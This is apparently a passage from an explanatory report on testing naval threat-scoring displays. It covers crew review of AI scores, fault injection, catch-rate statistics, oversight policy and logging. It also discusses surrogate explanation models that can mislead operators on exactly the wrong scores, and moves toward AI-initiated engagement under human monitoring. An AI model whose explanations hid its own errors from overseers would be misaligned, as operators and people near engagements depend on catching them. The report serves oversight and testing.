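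| Delay the advice | 30 seconds in the meal task | No better than the quicker forms of forced reflection | Impossible | Too slow |
| Reveal evidence on request | A click and the reading time | Helped in the meal task as one of three designs; choosing the amount of information did not improve accuracy in the vehicle task | Useful only for one item | Practical |
| Show the strongest reason for and against | About 5 seconds, as an estimate | No direct test under a deadline | Barely possible | Practical |

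The shortened challenge procedure allows five seconds for reading the main evidence, counter-evidence and fault warning. The whole procedure takes 20 seconds, so if 50 seconds are available, 30 remain for the decision and the order. Asking for a judgement first would take 14 of those seconds and leave 16. A 30-second delay would use all 30.

Showing evidence only on request takes little time from operators who don't need it, but a hurried operator may not open the one item that matters. In the meal task, the AI's whole suggestion was hidden behind a button, so people had to start thinking before they saw it. A panel that shows the score and hides only the counter-evidence would instead anchor the operator on the score, then require extra time to see the information that could correct it. This is another reason to keep the main counter-evidence in the first view.

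The short panel is the most sensible choice for urgent tracks, even though it hasn't been tested directly, because it takes little time to read and shows the operator one reason the score might be wrong. It can't show a fact missing from the software's records, such as a returning jet's failed radio, so it's worth adding a line listing what nobody has checked.

### Help prepared before the deadline

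Some help takes almost no time during an attack because the crew or the software prepares it beforehand. But an explanation that appears after the alarm takes time to read. At four words a second, a typical pace for silent reading, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds, and the supersonic missile leaves only 12. Even an accurate paragraph of that length from a language model would be no use to the operator.

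Regular tests of the interrogator can save the operator time. If a test fails, the panel can show "IFF unverified" as soon as the next track appears, so the operator doesn't have to compare reply times from several aircraft. The software can also calculate in advance what each score would be without IFF. If a fault occurs, the panel can then immediately show that Track A's score falls from 0.89 to 0.44.

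The operator can also make their own judgement early. The jet from the coastal airfield appears seven and a half minutes before it could reach the ship. If the operator records a first judgement while the jet is still far away, there is plenty of time for the extra 14 seconds, and the score can appear well before the jet is in launch range. A sea-skimming missile doesn't leave time for this, so the crew has to agree beforehand which facts would stop an engagement, such as a friendly jet due to return on the same bearing.

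Prepared information can be wrong or go out of date. The Gettysburg crew, for example, wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. A panel that displays "no friendly aircraft due" should therefore show when someone last confirmed it, and the software should remove the statement when the flight plan changes or the link to the carrier fails.

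## Testing a threat display before crews rely on it

None of the experiments described so far combined trained naval crews, deadlines of a few seconds and deliberately wrong threat scores, so a navy has to test its own display. A sensible test has four steps:

1. Check that the scores are calibrated.
2. Check that the evidence on the screen really affects the score.
3. Introduce sensor and library faults, and see whether the software reports them.
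4. Compare crews who use a bare score, evidence alone, and both, under realistic deadlines.

The order matters because the first two steps need only recorded tracks and a computer. If the display fails either step, testers have no reason to bring crews into a simulator. They should also write down the pass marks before they see any results.

### Checks that need no crew

Testers should check calibration on tracks that the engineers did not use for training, from waters like those where the ship will operate. The highest score band often has few tracks, but if about 89 per cent of them are hostile, testers need about 150 tracks in that band to measure the share to within 5 percentage points.

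To check the evidence, testers can replay Track A with the interrogator marked as broken and see whether the software produces 0.44, the score the panel shows when the missing IFF reply is excluded. If the software adds up likelihood ratios, any difference is a programming error.

The explanation for a neural network's output may come from a different model. In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues describe a prototype from the defence company Raytheon that explains software for recognising aircraft in images. They trained a second model, one easier to interpret, on the original classifier's inputs and outputs, and used it to produce the explanations. They prefer methods that work with any classifier, because classifiers change constantly and suppliers may keep the details secret.

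The second model can imitate the original well and still mislead an operator. Suppose 5 per cent of the classifier's scores are wrong, and the two models agree on 95 per cent of tracks. The models could disagree on every wrong score, and those are the scores an operator most needs to understand. Testers should measure agreement separately for the tracks the classifier gets wrong.

### Introducing faults

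The faults that affected USS Gettysburg's IFF make good test cases, and the table adds three others.

| Fault | What the display should show |
|---|---|
| IFF repeats old replies | The age of each reply, and "IFF unverified" |
| IFF replies don't connect to tracks from other ships | "Replies received but not linked" |
| A library entry names the wrong owner | The date of the library and the next-closest entry |
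| A radar signal comes from another aircraft on the same bearing | Both tracks on that bearing |
| The software assumes the worst case when unsure | That setting, beside the score |

The last fault comes from an incident on an aircraft carrier off Virginia. Dorton and Harper heard about it during a study of naval intelligence and describe it in *Trustable AI* (2021). A junior watchstander reported a dangerous aerial threat to the tactical action officer, who nearly sent the crew to battle stations before realising the threat could not be in that area. The software was set to classify a track as the most dangerous object it couldn't rule out, and the watchstander didn't know this. It took the watchstander nearly half the deployment to regain the officer's trust.

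A test of the software alone could miss this problem, because the software was working as designed. The test should therefore include both broken equipment and settings that an operator could misunderstand.

Testers should first count how many faults the software detects, and then how crews respond with and without a warning:

overall catch rate = d × catch rate with a warning + (1 − d) × catch rate without one

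Here *d* is the share of wrong scores for which the display warns of the fault. If *d* is 70 per cent, and crews reject 80 per cent of wrong scores with a warning and 20 per cent without, they catch 62 per cent of wrong scores overall. Raising *d* to 90 per cent would increase this to 74 per cent, even if crews responded to warnings as before. Some test runs should have no faults, to check for false warnings, because a false "IFF unverified" warning would lead crews to discount good evidence.

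### Crews and deadlines

In the final step, comparable crews work through the same scenarios with different displays. If crews do better with a score and evidence than with a score alone, the evidence is helping. If they do better still with evidence alone, the score is probably anchoring their judgement.

Crews who see only the evidence can't reject a score, but the software should still calculate one in the background. Testers can then measure how often the crew is right when the hidden score is wrong, which is equivalent to the catch rate, and how often the crew is wrong when the score is right, which is equivalent to the wrongful rejection rate.

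The deadlines should match those of real threats, such as the 12 seconds, 50 seconds and four and a half minutes in the earlier examples. Testers should report results for each deadline separately.

The other conditions should be realistic too. *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* (Babick, 2026) sets out requirements from the viewpoint of a destroyer's executive officer, the ship's second-in-command. Babick points out that watchstanders often work six hours on and six hours off for weeks, and that a ship can lose its satellite link during a fight. He wants AI that runs on the ship's own hardware and sailors who trust it enough to use it but still think for themselves. He also asks whether losing the AI in a battle would leave the crew with a problem they hadn't trained for.

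Babick's detailed examples are about maintenance, ship's records and emergency procedures, but the same demands apply to a threat display. Testers should include some tired watchstanders, cut the ship's outside links in some runs, and switch the display off partway through others to see whether the crew can still identify aircraft.

They also need to decide what happens if the crew runs out of time. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 and has not published. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems.

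Suppose a crew faces 100 wrong "hostile" scores, rejects 60, accepts 25 and doesn't answer 15 in time. The system makes 25 false engagements if it needs the crew's consent to fire, but 40 if it fires unless the crew stops it, because it also fires on the 15 unanswered scores. A test in one mode therefore can't justify approval for the other.

### When crew review beats automatic acceptance

Review by a crew can make results worse, because people reject some correct scores as well as wrong ones. Let *e* be the share of scores that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *r* the wrongful rejection rate. A system that accepted every score would be right in a share 1 − e of cases. With review, the earlier formula for overall accuracy gives (1 − e) × (1 − r) + e × c, and subtracting 1 − e leaves the gain from review:

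gain = e × c − (1 − e) × r

Review therefore improves accuracy only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × r, which means:

c > (1 − e) × r ÷ e

If 10 per cent of a system's scores are wrong and crews reject 4 per cent of the correct ones, they must catch more than 36 per cent of the wrong ones to be more accurate than the system alone. If they catch 30 per cent, the crew and system together are right 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the system alone. If they catch 60 per cent, they are right 91.5 per cent of the time, even if they reject 5 per cent of the correct scores.

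The table shows how the required catch rate changes as the software improves.

| Share of scores that are wrong | Catch rate needed if r is 4 per cent | Catch rate needed if r is 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 9 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 36 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 76 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 2 per cent | Impossible | 49 per cent |

When the software is very accurate, even a crew that catches every error can lower overall accuracy by rejecting too many correct scores. Reducing wrongful rejections may then matter as much as catching errors. Evidence displays often reduce wrongful rejections, as Chan found in an experiment with vessels and Nguyen found in one with drone alerts.

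### Separate figures for misses and false engagements

The inequality gives every error the same weight, but errors on a warship are rarely equally bad. A false engagement is an attack on an aircraft or vessel that isn't hostile, and a miss is a failure to act against a hostile one.

Accuracy alone cannot show which of two threat displays is better, because it counts false engagements and misses equally. Suppose crews make 80 errors in 1,000 tracks with each display, so both are 92 per cent accurate. With the first, they make 70 false engagements and 10 misses, and with the second, 20 false engagements and 60 misses. If a false engagement is ten times as harmful as a miss, the weighted errors total 710 for the first display and 260 for the second, so the second is much better. If a miss is three times as harmful as a false engagement, the totals are 100 and 200, and the first is better.

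The value of crew review also depends on these costs. For tracks that the software scores as hostile, rejecting a wrong score prevents a false engagement, and rejecting a correct one causes a miss. With L_false and L_miss for the two losses, review is worthwhile if:

e × c × L_false > (1 − e) × r × L_miss

Here *e*, *c* and *r* cover only the tracks scored as hostile. In the case that failed the simple inequality, *e* was 10 per cent, *c* was 30 per cent and *r* was 4 per cent. Review is clearly worthwhile in that case if a false engagement is three times as bad as a miss, because the left side is then 0.09 and the right side 0.04. It isn't worthwhile if a miss is three times as bad as a false engagement, because the left side is then 0.03 and the right side 0.11. For tracks scored as harmless, the two losses swap sides in the inequality.

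The harm from each kind of error depends on the mission, and testers can't know it in advance. They should report the catch rate and the wrongful rejection rate separately for "hostile" and "harmless" scores, so that a commander can weigh the errors for the actual operation.

### How many wrong scores a test needs

Good software makes few errors, so a test of ordinary length says little about whether crews catch them. If 5 per cent of scores are wrong, 200 tracks include about 10 wrong ones. Suppose crews catch 7 of them. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion, is:

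[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

With p = 0.7, n = 10 and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the interval runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. The result is therefore consistent with a crew that misses most errors or one that catches almost nine in ten.

To measure a catch rate of about 70 per cent to within 10 points, testers need roughly:

n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1² = 81 wrong scores

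At an error rate of 5 per cent, the test requires about 1,600 tracks. At two minutes per track, testing one display with one deadline would take 54 hours of simulator time.

Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes that every judgement is independent. Testers learn less from ten wrong scores judged by one cautious crew than from ten judged by different crews. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of wrong scores per crew and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same crew. If *m* is 10 and ρ is 0.1, the test needs about 154 wrong scores from 15 or 16 crews.

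Comparing two displays takes more wrong scores than testing one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 70 per cent in the share of wrong scores that operators catch, testers need about 350 independent wrong scores for each display. Detecting a rise from 50 to 70 per cent takes only about 90. A navy with a small budget can therefore detect only large differences, and a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't prove that two displays are equally safe.

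### How seeded errors change operators' expectations

Testers can save time by adding wrong scores deliberately. If they raise the share of wrong scores from 5 to 20 per cent, they need about 400 tracks to get 81 of them, instead of about 1,600. But operators who see one wrong score in five soon learn to distrust the software. They will probably check more and catch a larger share of errors than they would at sea, where the software may be right for days at a time. They may also reject more correct scores.

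The extra errors distort the comparison with automatic acceptance even if crews behave the same way. The table gives the results at both error rates, assuming that crews catch 60 per cent of wrong scores and reject 5 per cent of correct ones.

| Share of scores that are wrong | Software alone | Software with crew review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent, in the test | 80 per cent right | 88 per cent right |
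| 5 per cent, at sea | 95 per cent right | 93 per cent right |

Review looks very useful in the test and slightly harmful at sea. Testers should therefore measure *c* and *r* in the test, then calculate the gain from review using the error rate expected in service.

Testers can find out how much expectations matter by giving some crews wrong scores 5 per cent of the time and others 20 per cent, without telling either group the rate. They can also give each crew a long run of correct scores followed by a single wrong one. This second test is closer to conditions at sea, but it produces only one useful result per crew. If 10 of 20 crews catch the error, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. A practical compromise is to use runs with many seeded errors to find weaknesses in the display, and a smaller number of realistic runs to check that the measured catch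 rate is not badly inflated.

### What US rules require

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both fully autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that identifies potential targets, alerts an operator to them and ranks selected targets. The directive probably covers a threat display connected to a ship's missiles but not a collision alert on the bridge.

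The boundary is uncertain, though. Just Security, a website on law and national security, noted in July 2026 that people routinely confuse the categories of autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the chain of software from sensor to weapon should itself count as a weapon system. That reading would make it much harder to treat a threat display as only an information tool.

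The directive requires technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", but those personnel could be engineers ashore. It also requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", and gives the example of a display that clearly shows which actions belong to the operator and which to the system. The directive doesn't require the display to show why a track has a high score, so a display with clear buttons and an unexplained score might comply.

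The directive requires realistic testing against an opponent who adapts, and it counts faulty interaction between people and machines as a possible cause of failure. But it sets no minimum catch rate, deadline or sample size, and leaves officials to establish "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It defines an unintended engagement but has no term for a failure to engage an attacker, although it says that minimising failures doesn't mean never firing. Testers who followed its definitions closely could easily report unintended engagements in detail and neglect missed attackers.

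Many naval displays would also not need the most senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised autonomous systems that defend a crewed ship against urgent or overwhelming attacks by engaging objects rather than people. These systems must still pass testing and legal review, but lower-level officials decide whether the evidence is good enough.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that, so anyone approving a display should check whether a newer version has replaced the 2023 text. The memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines each term, but it does not mention explainability. It also set an early October deadline for standard test methods, which officials may classify. These methods could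 fill some of the directive's gaps, but the memorandum does not require a measure of how well operators catch wrong advice.

### What the UK and NATO require

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its rules for AI across defence in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the 2024 version requires "appropriate human oversight", and the wider policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), refers to meaningful human control through involvement suited to the context. The wider policy comes closer than the American directive to requiring an evidence display. One of its principles is that relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in ways to achieve this. A threat score is an output, so a display with no route from the score to its evidence would be hard to justify under this principle.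 However, the policy sets no numerical threshold for appropriate understanding. It allows for differences between roles in the understanding needed, and for models that are hard to explain fully.

NATO adopted its principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The principle of explainability and traceability calls for applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. A separate principle, which The Cove quotes, requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The explainability principle does not specify who must understand the system or how quickly. An investigator with a week and an operator with 50 seconds need very different explanations, and a system could satisfy the principle by serving only the investigator.

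A navy can use any of these texts to support a demand for an acceptance test, but none sets a pass mark, so the buyer has to put the figures in the contract. For example, the contract could require a catch rate of at least 60 per cent and a wrongful rejection rate of at most 3 per cent within 50 seconds, with limits on the uncertainty of both.

### Whether programmes follow the rules

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits US government agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools to identify targets and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that, in the survey, officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use. Four said their requirements didn't match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible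 AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten officials can't represent 300 projects, but monitoring after deployment is hard to add if nobody planned for it.

The Pentagon's AI office is partly responsible for turning broad principles into testable requirements. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI by February. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. Programme managers may therefore wait a long time for a central definition of "explainable".

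### Training the operators

The US directive requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in what a system can do and how to use it. The incident off Virginia suggests that training for a threat display has to cover what the score measures, which settings affect it and what the software does when a classification is uncertain. Operators should also practise with failed sensors and wrong scores, including a wrong score after a long run of correct ones.

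Dorton and Harper collected nine accounts of people in naval intelligence gaining or losing trust in an AI tool. How well the person understood the tool played a part in eight of them, including all five cases of lost trust. One signals collector learned that a tool was good at drawing attention to signals but poor at classifying them, and used it accordingly. Nine remembered incidents can't show how common such problems are, and the accounts are about trust, not accuracy. But they do support teaching operators where a tool fails, since a single reliability figure would not have helped the collector divide the work this way.

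The crews in the acceptance test should get the same training as ordinary crews. If the supplier's experts coach the test crews for a week and the fleet gets a two-hour course, the measured catch rate won't apply to the fleet.

### Retesting after software updates

The directive requires further tests when a system changes after its initial operational testing, to ensure that critical safety features still work. It doesn't specify whether a crew's ability to catch errors counts as one of those features. An update can weaken that ability even when it makes the software more accurate.

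Suppose an update reduces the number of wrongly scored tracks from 50 to 40 in a stored set of 1,000. If the old version scored 25 of those 40 correctly, most of the remaining errors are new to the crew. Operators who have learned to distrust the software near airports, for instance, may not know that it now makes mistakes about helicopters. Testers can find such changes by running both versions on the same stored tracks. If the new errors differ in kind, crews need another simulator test and new training. If a second model produces the explanations, engineers also have to retrain and recheck it, or its explanations will still describe the old classifier.

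Pressure to approve systems quickly could discourage this work. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems. The memo bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. It also allows temporary approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. It doesn't apply to threat displays in general. Avoiding duplicate reviews is reasonable, but nobody can tell whether a new model is a material change without comparing its errors with the old model's. Running the comparison on stored tracks takes little enough effort to do for every update, including those a ship receives at sea.

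### Records that investigators and testers can use

A Pentagon instruction on software took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. A person must also approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions. These rules cover AI that helps write software, so they don't by themselves ensure a record of which classifier scored a particular aircraft.

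A threat display needs its own log. Besides the record of overrides described earlier, it should store the following for each large change in a score:

- the versions of the classifier, the explanation software and the library
- the sensor readings, their age and the sensor health
- the score, and the evidence that was visible on the screen
- what the operator opened, and when
- the true identity, if anyone establishes it later

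The log should distinguish evidence the software held from evidence the operator saw. Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had the recorded altitude but had to rely on people's memories of what they had read on their consoles.

Logs also let a navy check its test results against experience. Suppose the acceptance test found that 5 per cent of scores were wrong. Among 500 tracks whose identity the fleet later confirms, about 25 scores should be wrong, and the number would rarely exceed 35 by chance. If the logs show 40 wrong scores, the software or the conditions it operates in have probably changed, and engineers should look for the cause before crews continue to rely on the score.

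The confirmed tracks will not be a fair sample of all tracks. A crew can confirm that an aircraft was friendly when it lands on the carrier, or civil when it reaches its airport, but the crew may never learn what a silent aircraft intended if it turned away. The logs will therefore be better evidence of false alarms than of misses. A navy can partly make up for this by flying some of its own aircraft as attackers in exercises, without telling the crew which ones they are, and then comparing the logs with the roles it assigned.
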